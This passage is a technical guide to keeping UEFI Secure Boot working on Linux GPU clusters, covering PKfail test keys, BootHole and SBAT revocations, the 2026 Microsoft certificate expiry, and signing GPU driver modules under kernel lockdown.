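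The KEK list needs the same attention. If the operator removes Microsoft's boot-loader certificate from db but leaves Microsoft's key in KEK, the firmware will still accept db updates that Microsoft has signed. Microsoft distributes such updates to add its 2023 certificates, so someone with root could apply one and restore the trust the operator had removed. Removing Microsoft's key from KEK prevents this, but the operator must then sign every revocation update in-house. The TPM records all four lists in PCR 7, so a verifier that checks this register would detect the change after a restart.

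### PKfail: test keys in finished products

These protections fail if an outsider holds the private half of the PK. The firmware company AMI supplied test PKs with its reference code and expected server and computer makers to replace them, but many did not. The certificates had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names, but no automatic check prevented a maker from shipping them, as CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) points out.

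Binarly found the problem in early 2024 while extending its firmware scanner to report outdated dbx lists, according to its LABScon slides (2024). Its researchers noticed the odd name on some PKs and then found the private half of one of them in leaked source code, which someone, allegedly an employee of a firmware developer, had published on GitHub. The key was in an encrypted file with a four-character password. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) dates the leak to 2022, but Binarly (2025) gives 2023. The repository stayed public for at least four months.

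An attacker who has the private key and administrator rights on the node can add their own KEK, use it to approve a malicious boot program, and restart the node. This requires no bug in the firmware's code, and Secure Boot still shows as on afterwards.

Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images from about the previous decade and found 22 different test keys on almost 850 device models. More than 10% of all the images contained a test key, as did 8% of those from the last four years. The newest affected image dated from June 2024, a month before Binarly published its findings. Lenovo had published an advisory about the same mistake in 2016. The number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020, then rose again.

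After publication, Binarly let anyone upload firmware for a free check. By the LABScon talk, it had received 10,095 images and found test keys in 791 of them, about 8%. Four of the keys were new, three from AMI and one from Supermicro. Candid.Technology put the total at 972 models. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload an image, so the 8% is not an estimate for servers in general.

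The affected machines included servers for AI work. Binarly lists Gigabyte's G492-ID0, a GPU server, with firmware from May 2024 that contained the leaked key. Several of Gigabyte's newer G593 GPU servers had a different AMI test key. Binarly did not report a leak of that key, but AMI had shared its test keys with many companies, so operators should not rely on the key being secret. Fujitsu told CERT/CC that its data-centre servers were affected, and Supermicro said its latest BIOS versions had fixed the problem. Gigabyte had not given CERT/CC a statement when the notice was last revised in January 2025.

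To detect a test key on Linux, an administrator can run `efi-readvar -v PK` and look for "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP" in the certificate's subject and issuer. Searching a firmware file for the same words is less reliable because it fails if the key is compressed. A test key may contain neither phrase, so it also helps to compare the certificate with Binarly's published list.

To repair an affected machine, the operator first updates the firmware, because the old firmware may hold the test key as its factory default and restore it at the next reset. The operator then enrols a new PK and reads it back, since an update may leave the stored key in place. Binarly (2024) advises treating the machine as compromised and checking or replacing KEK, db and dbx too. CERT/CC hosts a tool that Microsoft and its partners wrote to replace test PKs.

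### Enrolling a new rack

Suppose a rack of eight GPU servers will boot one Linux image over the network. The operator wants to enroll its own PK, KEK and boot-loader certificate, along with Microsoft's option ROM certificate for the cards.

1. Create separate key pairs for the PK, the KEK and the boot files. Keep the first two in a hardware security module (a device that signs without revealing the key), preferably offline. One PK for the fleet is reasonable. The NSA considers a unique PK per machine more secure, but then someone has to sign every KEK change separately for each machine.
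2. Put one server on an isolated network, update its firmware, save the four factory lists and check the PK for a test key.
3. Find out which option ROMs the server runs and who signed them. If the firmware supports audit mode, it will run everything and record which files the proposed lists would have approved. Obtain newer firmware for any card with only a 2011 signature, or add the hash of its ROM to db.
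4. Sign the boot loader and kernel, then clear the PK to enter setup mode. Start from a known image, since any software that runs now can change the lists.
5. Write db, dbx and KEK, and the PK last, because enrolling it ends setup mode. Fill dbx with the current public revocations. An added signature doesn't alter the hash that the firmware compares, so dbx will still block a vulnerable boot loader that the operator has signed by mistake.
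6. Restart, turn on enforcement and select deployed mode if the firmware offers it. After the checks below pass, apply the same files to the other seven servers.

`mokutil --sb-state` should report that Secure Boot is enabled, and the firmware should be in user or deployed mode. The Compatibility Support Module, which starts older operating systems without Secure Boot, should be off. The operator should then read back all four lists and compare them with the intended files. These results come from the node itself, so the TPM's record of the lists is a useful second source.

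Testing what the firmware should reject is just as important. It should refuse to start an unsigned boot file, but a server with factory keys would do that too. Trying to boot a stock shim signed only by Microsoft shows whether the customisation worked, because the firmware should reject it under the new lists. The firmware should also reject a db update signed by an unrelated key.

The last test is to fully power-cycle the node and boot it over the network through each card it may need to boot from. All GPUs and network cards should then appear in Linux. If a boot card does not work, an administrator can restore the saved factory lists through the BMC's console.

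These checks need repeating after a mainboard replacement or any repair that may have changed the firmware settings. Microsoft warns that switching Secure Boot off and on again can restore the default certificates on some machines. A technician who does this to run a diagnostic tool could return a node to the factory lists, and Secure Boot would still show as enabled.

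## Revoking vulnerable boot loaders and replacing the certificates that expired in 2026

The lists an operator enrols go out of date. Researchers keep finding flaws in validly signed boot loaders, and somebody has to add those loaders to dbx. Microsoft's 2011 certificates also expired in 2026, which limits what Microsoft can still sign for machines without newer ones.

Installing a fixed boot loader does not protect a node if an attacker can still replace it with the old signed one. Haxby (2020) gave this warning in *multiple secure boot grub2 and linux kernel vulnerabilities* when Linux distributors disclosed BootHole, and added that only a dbx update stops the attack. The old boot loader can come from a different Linux vendor than the node's own.

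### BootHole and the space in dbx

BootHole, a flaw Eclypsium found in 2020, lets a malformed GRUB configuration file run code during boot by making GRUB write past the end of a buffer. Vendors do not sign GRUB configuration files because they differ from machine to machine.

The repair involved much of the Linux industry. Haxby's announcement of 29 July 2020 listed seven more GRUB flaws and two in the Linux kernel. Distributors had to release newly signed copies of shim, GRUB and the kernel so that machines could still boot once the old files were in dbx, but old installation media would permanently stop working. The shim project's *UEFI shim bootloader secure boot life-cycle improvements*, a later design document, describes many person-months of coordination, multiplied by the number of signing authorities, deployments and devices, with updates to the last machines expected to take years.

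The BootHole revocation also used a lot of storage. It added 3 certificates and 150 file hashes to dbx, taking up about 10 kB of the 32 kB that UEFI machines typically reserve for revocations. Each hash entry takes 48 bytes, 32 for the SHA-256 hash and 16 for an identifier of whoever added it. The 150 entries therefore take 7,200 bytes, which leaves roughly 2,800 bytes for the certificates, or a little over 900 each, a plausible size for a certificate.

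At 48 bytes per hash, a 32 kB dbx is full after about 680 hashes. The revocations for BootHole and earlier ones could together already take almost 15 kB. In March 2026 a commenter on a Microsoft forum counted 431 dbx updates for x64 machines. If each is a single hash, they take 20,688 bytes, nearly two thirds of the space.

Revoking the certificate behind the signatures would take far less space but block too many files. Even the subordinate certificates Microsoft uses for day-to-day signing each cover about a year's worth of files, including option ROMs. The shim project therefore looked for a way to revoke all old versions of one program at once.

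### SBAT: revoking by generation number

Under Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), each boot program contains a short label with its component name and a generation number. Developers raise the number only when they fix a security flaw. The signature covers the label, so an attacker cannot edit it. A separate policy sets the lowest acceptable generation for each component.

Vendors often modify GRUB, so a file can have one number for the common GRUB code and another for the vendor's own version. The shim project's example is a fictional Vendor C:

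| Event | Label on Vendor C's current GRUB | Minimum in the policy | Newly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | `grub,3` and `grub.vendorc,1` | `grub,3` | |
| Developers fix a flaw in the common code | `grub,4` and `grub.vendorc,1` | `grub,4` | Every vendor's GRUB at generation 3 |
| Vendor C discovers that it merged the fix badly | `grub,4` and `grub.vendorc,2` | `grub,4` and `grub.vendorc,2` | Vendor C's faulty build |
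| Developers fix another flaw in the common code | `grub,5` and `grub.vendorc,2` | `grub,5` | Every vendor's GRUB at generation 4 |

A file has to meet every minimum that names one of its components. After Vendor C's mistake, a Debian GRUB labelled `grub,4` and `grub.debian,1` still runs because the policy contains no minimum for `grub.debian`, and no other vendor has to release anything. In the last row, the entry for Vendor C is no longer necessary because `grub,5` already excludes the faulty build, so the list can shrink. One sample policy in the document has four entries and takes 35 bytes, less than a single hash in dbx.

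Shim, not the firmware, enforces the policy. The minimums are in a variable called SbatLevel, which software can change only before the operating system takes over. Shim also has a built-in copy of them. At each start, shim compares its own label with the policy and then checks every program it loads. Linux can read the current policy through a second, read-only variable.

SBAT has several gaps. If the firmware starts an operator-signed GRUB or kernel directly, without shim, nothing checks the generation, and the operator has to revoke old builds through dbx. SBAT also works only for labelled programs. The first version covered shim and GRUB but not the Linux kernel, so revoking a flawed kernel meant revoking the key that had signed it. The generation numbers are reliable only if vendors do their work correctly, as Vendor C's bad merge illustrates. Shims that predate SBAT do not check the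 policy.

### Eleven forgotten shims

In February 2026 ESET reported eleven such shims to CERT/CC, all version 0.9 or earlier. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* explains that any one of them was enough to bypass Secure Boot on a machine that trusted Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate. According to CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (VU#616257, 2026), some came from old Linux releases such as Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 7.2. Others came from a disk-wiping tool, PC diagnostics software and the exam system of Finland's Matriculation Examination Board.

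SBAT does not stop shims older than 15.3, the first version to support it. The firmware accepts an old shim whose signature is valid and whose hash is not in dbx. That shim then accepts an old GRUB from the same vendor without reading its SBAT label or the SBAT policy. A node can therefore have a strict SBAT policy and still run both files. SBAT reduces the number of hashes that dbx needs, but it cannot replace dbx, because only dbx can block the old shim itself.

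Attackers could pair these shims with many flawed programs. Some of the shims accept fewer than ten later boot programs and others close to a hundred, dated from 2013 to 2025. One of these programs, a GRUB from an Oracle Linux 7.1 installation disc, includes modules that can load unsigned code by design, so an attacker would not need to exploit a memory error like BootHole.

CERT/CC's notice covers the shims under two vulnerability numbers, CVE-2026-8863 and CVE-2026-10797. In CVE-2026-10797, shim's check for revoked certificates and its signature verification read the signature's length from different places, so an altered file can hide a revoked certificate from the first check and still pass the second. Shim's developers fixed this about ten years ago, but nobody revoked the copies that vendors had already built. Versions before 0.9 also ignore the owner's list of revoked MOKs, so an attacker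 with one of these shims could still use programs signed with a key that a cluster has revoked through that list.

Microsoft revoked all eleven shims on 9 June 2026, sixteen weeks after ESET's report and three weeks after the planned date of 19 May. Any node whose dbx predates the revocation still runs them if it trusts the 2011 certificate. A node can be exposed even if its firmware contains none of the shims, which is easy to miss in the vendor statements in CERT/CC's notice. Gigabyte found none in its firmware but acknowledged that a machine without the dbx update remains exposed to a shim supplied by an attacker.

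Other vulnerable shims probably remain undiscovered. Volunteers have reviewed shims in a public repository since 2017, but earlier shims have no such record, and ESET concludes that nobody can reliably say how many are still trusted. Removing the 2011 third-party certificate from db, as the previous section describes, also protects against the undiscovered ones.

Nine days after the June revocation, CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), or VU#457458, listed twelve more vulnerable files that ESET had reported. Eleven are UEFI Shells and one is a copy of GRUB. Hardware vendors, including Acer, AMD, ASUS and Gigabyte, signed the files with their own certificates, so each file works only on machines that trust its vendor's certificate.

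Fewer machines are exposed, but the revocations are harder to obtain because they go into vendor-specific dbx lists. AMD declined to assign a vulnerability number because the affected product was out of support. Supermicro said the problem does not apply to its products, while Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo had given no statement. An operator who holds the KEK can add the twelve hashes to dbx without waiting for the server maker. The case is also a reason to remove the maker's certificate from db if the node boots and updates without it.

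### What expired, and what still works

Microsoft gives these dates and replacements:

| Certificate from 2011 | Expired in 2026 | Replacement | What needs the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 | New Microsoft updates to db and dbx |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 | New third-party boot loaders, including shim |
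| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June | Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 | New third-party option ROMs |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October | Windows UEFI CA 2023 | New Windows boot loaders |

Nodes that booted before these dates still boot, because the firmware checks whether a signature is valid and whether db contains the certificate, but not whether the certificate has expired. According to Debian's wiki, only machines with faulty firmware may be exceptions. On 31 October, after the last of the dates, Windows Forum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) stated that expired certificates do not stop Windows from starting.

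The expiry does not block vulnerable boot loaders. The eleven shims kept working after 27 June because firmware accepts everything Microsoft signed with an expired certificate until the operator removes the certificate from db or revokes it.

Missing 2023 certificates cause problems with files that Microsoft signs from now on. If db lacks Microsoft UEFI CA 2023, the node will reject the next security release of shim. If db lacks the option ROM certificate, the node will reject the ROM on a card whose firmware has only the new signature. On a GPU cluster, the first symptom could well be a node that no longer boots over the network after a technician replaces a failed network card. If KEK lacks the 2023 key, the node cannot accept future revocations from Microsoft.

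Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) confirms that a machine can still install the 2023 certificates after the old ones have expired, which includes nodes not updated by June. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) could be read as saying otherwise, because it warns that a machine without the 2023 certificates can no longer receive new protection for the early boot process, including updates to the Secure Boot databases.

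The two are consistent because of when Microsoft signed each update. Microsoft used the old KEK key, before it expired, to sign the update that adds the 2023 certificates to db, and the firmware does not check the date. According to an answer on a Microsoft forum, later db and dbx updates will have only the new key's signature. Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* similarly reports that existing db updates keep working but Microsoft cannot sign new revocations with the old key. A node without the new KEK will therefore mainly miss future revocations. It should still accept the June 2026 update that blocks the eleven shims, because Microsoft released it two weeks before the key expired.

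Sources also disagree about switching Secure Boot off. Microsoft warns against doing so to get around the expiry. CIQ, which supports Rocky Linux, recommends in *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June* switching it off during firmware updates on physical servers and back on afterwards. Switching it off and on can restore the factory keys on some machines, so an operator should do it only where the server maker requires it, and should read back all four lists before the node returns to work.

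### How Linux nodes receive the new certificates

The db update is the same for every machine that has Microsoft's old key in KEK, but the KEK update differs by server maker. Only the holder of the platform key, which on most servers is the maker, can approve a change to KEK. If a maker publishes no signed KEK update for an old model, Microsoft cannot supply one. An early article on the Linux news site LWN described the new KEK as signed by Microsoft, but a reader corrected this in a comment, and the correction is consistent with Microsoft's forum answer.

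On Windows, Microsoft distributes both updates. On Linux, fwupd downloads them from the Linux Vendor Firmware Service (LVFS). fwupd's *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates* describes a generic db update and a separate KEK update for each vendor. In *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation*, Ubuntu asks hardware makers to publish their signed KEK updates on LVFS.

Older versions of fwupd cannot install these updates, and vendors give different minimum versions. Google Cloud's *Update KEK and db certificates* requires 2.0.10 or later. Debian expected 2.0.8 to be enough, found that it was not, and recommends 2.0.20. The version in AlmaLinux 8 is too old, according to AlmaLinux (2026), so those machines need a manual update. Red Hat's *How to use fwupd to enroll the Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 certificate* also covers servers with no internet connection, which are common in clusters.

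An operator who holds the platform key can sign the KEK update without the maker, and one who has removed Microsoft's key from KEK doesn't need the update. Debian's guide says the expiry will not affect people who use only their own keys. That is true for their boot loaders, but a new card may still come with a ROM signed under the 2023 certificate, which the operator will have to approve.

A shim signed under both the 2011 and 2023 certificates starts on both old and new nodes. Some new machines come with only the 2023 certificates, many older ones have only the 2011 certificates, and both refuse a shim without a matching signature. From October 2025 until the expiry, Microsoft returned each approved submission in two copies, one signed under each certificate, and vendors could combine the signatures. Debian complains that this left too little time, since Microsoft had created the new keys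 in 2023. Steve (2026), a member of the team that reviews shims, was surprised in May at how few vendors were asking for dual-signed copies while they still could.

Red Hat met the deadline. On 10 June, its *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* announced dual-signed shims for x86 servers on all supported releases of RHEL 8, 9 and 10. Red Hat's Arm shim has only the 2023 signature, so RHEL nodes with Arm processors, such as NVIDIA's Vera, need the new certificate from the start.

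If an operator retires the 2011 certificate by adding it to dbx, the node will refuse the dual-signed shim, because one revoked signature is enough to block a file. Removing the certificate from db instead avoids this.

### Updates that left machines unable to boot

Revocations and key updates have stopped healthy machines from booting. Red Hat's first BootHole updates in July 2020 left some servers unable to start. In August 2024 a Windows update raised the minimum SBAT generation on some computers that also ran Linux, and shim then would not start because its generation was too low. Microsoft had intended to skip such computers but failed to recognise all of them.

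The certificate change has caused similar failures. On some platforms, including HP and Fujitsu machines, Linux users cannot install a db update by itself because earlier attempts left machines unable to boot. Red Hat advises installing the manufacturer's firmware update first and never forcing the db update.

A firmware reset can stop a node from booting months after a successful certificate update. The firmware keeps active key lists, which it uses at each start, and factory defaults, which it restores after a reset. The operating system updates only the active lists. If a technician resets a node whose defaults date from before 2023, the firmware will reject a boot loader that has only the new signature. Microsoft describes this failure on Windows, and a Linux node whose shim has only the 2023 signature should fail in the same way. Only a firmware update from the manufacturer changes the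 defaults.

A machine may also have too little free or contiguous variable memory for the update. According to fwupd, it then usually rejects the update and still boots. Resetting the Secure Boot keys to their factory values may free the space, but on a node with custom keys the reset also erases the operator's own lists.

### Updating a cluster

The sequence below is for a Linux cluster that still relies on some of Microsoft's certificates. It adapts Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* (2025), a guide for organisations that run Windows.

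1. **Take an inventory.** Group the nodes by maker, model, mainboard and firmware version, and record the four lists, the SBAT policy and the signatures on shim. To look for the new third-party certificate, run `mokutil --db | grep 'Microsoft UEFI CA 2023'`. AlmaLinux suggests searching for `UEFI CA 2023`, but this also matches the Windows and option ROM certificates, so a node that will refuse the next shim could pass. For KEK, search the output of `mokutil --kek` for `KEK 2K CA 2023`. The tool `uefi-dbx-audit` checks the revocations. Include spare nodes, rescue images and virtual machines, which have their own lists that an update to the host does not change.
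2. **Ask each server maker for two things:** firmware with the 2023 certificates among its defaults, and a signed KEK update for each model.
3. **Prepare for the changed measurements.** Save the current lists and collect the disk recovery keys, since a change to db or dbx alters PCR 7 and can keep the TPM from releasing sealed keys. The verifier also needs the new expected values, or it will shut out every updated node.
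4. **Run a pilot.** Microsoft recommends at least four machines of each type. Install the firmware first, then the db update, then the KEK update, and restart after each so that any failure has one obvious cause. Microsoft's forum answer treats the db and KEK updates as independent, so a missing KEK update need not delay db.
5. **Replace the boot files.** Install a dual-signed shim and a current GRUB on the pilot nodes, the network boot server and all rescue media.
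6. **Update dbx last.** CERT/CC warns that revoking old files before the new ones are in place may leave a machine with nothing it is willing to run. Afterwards, try to start one of the revoked shims on a pilot node and confirm that the firmware refuses it.
7. **Roll out in batches.** Begin with one rack and power-cycle each node fully before moving on. fwupd's developers report more than 10 million dbx updates with a success rate above 99%. Even at 99.5%, a cluster of 4,000 nodes would have 20 failures, so somebody should be ready to deal with them.
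8. **Deal with the exceptions.** If a maker offers no KEK update, the operator can enrol its own platform key and sign the change, sign each revocation in-house, or retire the machine.

The likely failures have different remedies:

| What happens | Probable cause | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The firmware refuses a new shim | db lacks Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 | Start a dual-signed shim, then add the certificate |
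| The node stops booting after a firmware reset | The factory lists predate 2023 | Start a dual-signed rescue image, restore the lists, then update the firmware |
| Shim refuses GRUB | GRUB's generation is below the SBAT minimum | Install a current GRUB from a current rescue image |
| A db or dbx update does not install | Too little variable memory | Update the firmware, or reset the keys if the node uses only factory ones |
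| The disk stays locked | PCR 7 has changed | Enter the recovery key, then seal the disk key again |

The rescue image must contain a current GRUB. It must also be dual-signed, because a node that has lost its 2023 certificates will reject an image with only the new signature. The operator should also be able to start the image through the BMC's virtual drive, in case the firmware has rejected the network card's option ROM.

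## Signing GPU drivers so that Secure Boot can stay on

The firmware and shim check the boot files up to the kernel. The kernel then has to check the code it loads into itself, including the GPU driver on a GPU node. If the kernel refuses the driver, the node still boots but has no working GPUs. Many administrators respond by switching Secure Boot off, and some vendors tell them to.

### How the kernel checks a module

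A kernel module is a file of code, usually a driver, that Linux can load while running. A module's signature is at the end of the file and covers everything before it, so stripping debugging information after signing invalidates the signature. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility*, the kernel does all the signature checking itself, so an attacker can't bypass the check by replacing the program that loads modules.

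The kernel looks for the signer's certificate in its keyrings, which are lists of certificates in memory. The main one, `.builtin_trusted_keys`, holds the certificates compiled into the kernel. Root can read this list but can add only certificates signed by a key already on it. The kernel may also import certificates from the firmware's db and, on common distributions, from shim's list of Machine Owner Keys (MOKs).

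A permissive kernel loads modules that are unsigned or signed by an unknown signer and marks itself as "tainted", while a restrictive kernel refuses them. A kernel is restrictive if it was built with `CONFIG_MODULE_SIG_FORCE` or booted with `module.sig_enforce=1` on its command line. Even a permissive kernel refuses a module whose signature does not match if the kernel has the signer's certificate.

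### Lockdown mode

Module signatures would give little protection if root could overwrite the kernel in memory. Lockdown mode, included in Linux since version 5.4, blocks the known ways of doing this and prevents the kernel from loading unsigned modules. The restrictions below come from the Linux man page *kernel_lockdown(7)*.

| What lockdown restricts | Ordinary use | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| `/dev/mem` and direct access to a card's registers | Hardware diagnostics | Root could change the kernel's memory, directly or through a device |
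| Writes to the processor's model-specific registers (MSRs) | Performance tuning | Root could redirect the processor to other code |
| debugfs | Driver debugging | Root could configure and drive hardware directly |
| kprobes and BPF | Tracing and performance analysis | Root could read or alter the kernel's data |
| Unsigned kernels started with kexec | Restarting without going through the firmware | Root could replace the kernel that Secure Boot approved |

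Lockdown has two modes. Integrity mode blocks changes to the running kernel, and confidentiality mode also blocks ways of reading its secrets. Distributions generally use integrity mode with Secure Boot, which leaves most tracing tools working. An administrator can turn lockdown on while the machine is running but must restart it to turn lockdown off, according to Linux Magazine's *Securing the Linux kernel with lockdown mode*.

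A custom kernel may not enable lockdown under Secure Boot, although the manual page describes this as automatic on x86 and Arm machines, because the default in the kernel's configuration text is "None". The `lsm=` option on the kernel command line, which is unsigned on a conventional installation, can also leave lockdown out. A build option that starts lockdown before every other security module should prevent this. On a running node, `cat /sys/kernel/security/lockdown` shows the current level.

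### Why GPU nodes have this problem

A distributor signs the modules it ships with its kernel, but GPU drivers usually come from elsewhere (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025, *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads*). A module also normally works only with the kernel version it was built for, so Dynamic Kernel Module Support (DKMS) recompiles the driver on the node after each kernel update. NVIDIA's *Kernel Modules* recommends DKMS packages for RHEL 8 and 9 and related distributions, and AMD's driver also relies on DKMS.

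Network and storage modules can fail in the same way. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot Activation and Deactivation*, written for a network management appliance, tells administrators to import the certificate for NVIDIA's network drivers before they enable Secure Boot. r-pufky's *Troubleshooting*, a set of personal notes, records the same failure for the ZFS file system. A node with eight working GPUs could therefore be unable to reach its training data.

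The cause is not obvious, because the installation can succeed. In an example from NVIDIA, a driver for RHEL 9 installs without a warning, but after the restart the status tool `nvidia-smi` reports that it cannot communicate with the driver. The real error, "Key was rejected by service", appears only when someone tries to load the module by hand. AMD's *Secure Boot Configuration Guide* lists two other messages for its driver, "Required key not available" and "Operation not permitted".

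`dkms status` can list a module as "installed" even though the kernel refuses to load it. This happened in the NVIDIA forum thread *Unexpected driver behavior*, where the machine had generated a signing key but nobody had enrolled the certificate. Running `modinfo -F signer nvidia` shows who signed the module, and `mokutil --list-enrolled` shows which MOKs the machine accepts.

### Where to sign the driver

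| Where signing happens | Who holds the private key | After a kernel update | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the distributor | Red Hat or Canonical, for example | Wait for a matching driver | Fewer kernel and driver versions to choose from |
| On a build system | The operator | Build and sign before the rollout | Someone has to maintain the build system |
| On each node | Every node | DKMS rebuilds and signs | Root on the node can sign anything |
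| In a driver container image | Whoever builds the image | Obtain an image for the new kernel | Uneven support for Secure Boot |

Modules signed by the distributor take the least work because the kernel already contains the certificate needed to verify them. NVIDIA's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux* describes such modules for RHEL 10, and Red Hat builds and signs both NVIDIA and AMD drivers from RHEL 10.1 onwards. With NVIDIA's precompiled modules, a package manager plugin blocks each new kernel until a matching driver is available. This prevents nodes from losing the use of their GPUs after an update, but it can also delay a kernel security fix.

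An operator that needs other driver versions can sign them on a build system. The kernel's `sign-file` tool can use a key inside a hardware security module, so the private key never has to be on the build machine's disk. *Installing Pre-Built Kernel Modules for Fedora* (2026), from Project Resistor, a small community project, points out that the operator can also test the modules before deployment, and that the machine that trusts the signing key doesn't have to store it. The build machine still needs protection, since an attacker who controls it can have a malicious driver signed.

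The nodes also need the certificate. Google Cloud's *Install GPU drivers* describes adding it to db in the virtual machine's image, which avoids having to confirm a MOK. Google tested this with Debian, RHEL, Rocky Linux and Ubuntu. However, with the certificate in db, anyone who steals the driver-signing key can also sign a boot loader that the firmware will accept. Compiling the certificate into the kernel instead avoids this because the firmware and shim never consult it there, but the operator then has to build its own kernel.

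An operator that builds its own kernel can build the driver in the same job. By default, the kernel's build process generates a new key pair if none exists. The job can sign the driver with the private key and then destroy that key so that no one can steal it later. Every driver update then requires a new kernel build.

### A signing key on the node defeats the purpose

With DKMS, the node signs each module that it compiles, so it needs the private key. Under AMD's instructions, the administrator generates a key for each machine and keeps it at a set location on the disk. An attacker with root can use that key to sign a malicious module, and loading a module requires root anyway, so the signature check stops almost no attackers. Unless the certificate is restricted to modules, the attacker can also sign a GRUB image or kernel that shim will accept, and so keep control of the node after a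 restart.

The kernel documentation warns that malware could use a leftover signing key, and advises destroying the key or moving it somewhere secure. Protecting the key with a password doesn't help with automatic rebuilds, because the node would need the password too. An old NVIDIA manual ruled out combining DKMS with the installer's signing feature because automated processes had no secure place to keep private keys.

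Enrolling a separate MOK on every node is also slow, because someone has to confirm each one at the console. At three minutes per node, 4,000 nodes would take 200 hours. The console may not be available. In *nvidia-smi command could communicate with nvidia driver (Microsoft azure N series)*, Maharjan (2024) reports setting a password during installation on a rented virtual machine but never seeing the screen for entering it. Putting one fleet-wide certificate in db while enrolling the other keys avoids a separate visit to each console.

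### Driver containers and instructions to disable Secure Boot

Kubernetes clusters often install the driver from a container. The container loads the module into the host's kernel, so the host's signature rules still apply. According to Red Hat, NVIDIA's GPU Operator compiles the driver in the cluster by default. In Red Hat's test, using containers with a precompiled driver saved two to three minutes, about half the time needed to provision a GPU node.

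NVIDIA's current troubleshooting page for the GPU Operator states that the Operator does not support Secure Boot, and tells users to disable Secure Boot on the server if the driver container fails. NVIDIA's older *Installing Precompiled and Canonical Signed Drivers on Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04* gives a setting that uses Canonical's signed modules on nodes with Secure Boot, but it covers only driver branches 470, 510 and 515, so it is little help with a new B200. It is probably safer to install signed modules in the host's system image and have the GPU Operator use those.

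NVIDIA's *Precompiled Driver Containers* explains how to build an image for a particular kernel. These containers need no compiler on the node, but they work only on x86 machines and don't support GPUDirect Storage, which moves data directly between storage and GPU memory. A precompiled driver may not be signed with a key that the node accepts, so the operator should check the signer before deployment.

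AMD's GPU Operator supports Secure Boot. The user can supply an image with modules that are already signed, or let the GPU Operator sign them with a private key stored as a Kubernetes secret. The second option carries the same risk as keeping the key on a node, but affects more nodes. AMD's example encodes the key in base64, which does not encrypt it, so anyone allowed to read the secret can sign modules for every node that accepts the key.

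Some cloud instructions also rule out Secure Boot. Microsoft's *Install AMD GPU drivers on Azure ND MI300X v5 Linux VMs* lists "Secure Boot: Disabled" as a requirement for an eight-GPU machine with version 6.2.2 of AMD's software. The kernel command line in that guide also permits MSR writes, which lockdown would block. Microsoft's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Extension for Linux*, an automatic installer, does not work with Secure Boot either, although Microsoft's *Install NVIDIA GPU drivers on N-series VMs running Linux* says that Canonical's signed drivers do.

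In its guide for Azure in China, Microsoft asks users of NVIDIA's GRID drivers, which are mainly for virtual workstations, to disable both Secure Boot and the virtual TPM. This stops the enforcement of signatures at boot and also removes the evidence needed for attestation.

### The operators' case for disabling it

The strongest practical argument against keeping Secure Boot on is lost GPU time, because the whole cluster stops training if a kernel update reaches every node before a signed driver does. NVIDIA's *System Capabilities Supported by vGPU* acknowledges that key management also takes staff time, but describes Secure Boot's effect on performance as minimal.

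Lockdown can also interfere with debugging and tuning. IBM's *Secure boot restrictions* lists hyptop, a performance monitor, among the affected tools. On a GPU node, lockdown is more likely to affect utilities that write MSRs or access a card's registers directly. In the forum post *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, an owner of a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer, wanted Secure Boot off to run diagnostics on a GPU that would not start.

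Switching Secure Boot off lets the node run an unsigned bootkit such as Bootkitty, and on most distributions it also leaves lockdown off. An attacker with root could then load a kernel module that hides files and processes from the monitoring software. Lockdown mainly helps by making it harder for root to tamper with the kernel in ways that defeat monitoring. It does not protect the weights from that attacker while a job is running, because root can usually read the job's files and memory.

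These drawbacks don't justify turning Secure Boot off across a cluster. Testing the driver with each new kernel prevents most of the outages, and engineers can debug on a few separate nodes with Secure Boot off. Those nodes should have no access to real weights. The TPM records the Secure Boot setting, so a verifier can enforce this restriction.

### One driver update on a rack

Suppose a rack of eight B200 servers boots from a shared Linux image, and the operator wants a newer release from NVIDIA's R580 driver branch. Google recommends this branch for the B200, and NVIDIA supports it until June 2028. The nodes already accept the operator's driver-signing certificate.

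1. Keep the kernel version unchanged, so that any new fault probably comes from the driver.
2. Start a clean, temporary build machine with the headers for exactly that kernel. It doesn't need a GPU. Compile all of the driver's modules, including `nvidia` and `nvidia-uvm`.
3. Strip the modules if necessary, then sign each one, with `KEY_URI` pointing to the key in the hardware security module: `scripts/sign-file sha256 "$KEY_URI" driver.x509 nvidia.ko`. Google's manual procedure instead copies the private key to the build machine and shreds it afterwards, which is simpler but exposes the key for a while.
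4. Check the signer with `modinfo`. This shows whose signature is attached but not whether it is valid, which only a test on a node can establish.
5. Add the modules and the matching NVIDIA software to a new system image. Remove DKMS, as Google suggests for Ubuntu, so that a node cannot replace a signed module with an unsigned build. Make sure the image contains no private key.
6. Boot one server from the image. Confirm that Secure Boot and lockdown are on, that `nvidia-smi` lists eight GPUs, and that the network and storage work. Run a short training job, then try to load a harmless unsigned module. The kernel should refuse it.
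7. Give the verifier the measurements of the new image. Let the jobs on the other seven servers finish, restart those servers in small groups, and keep the old image until all eight have passed the same checks.

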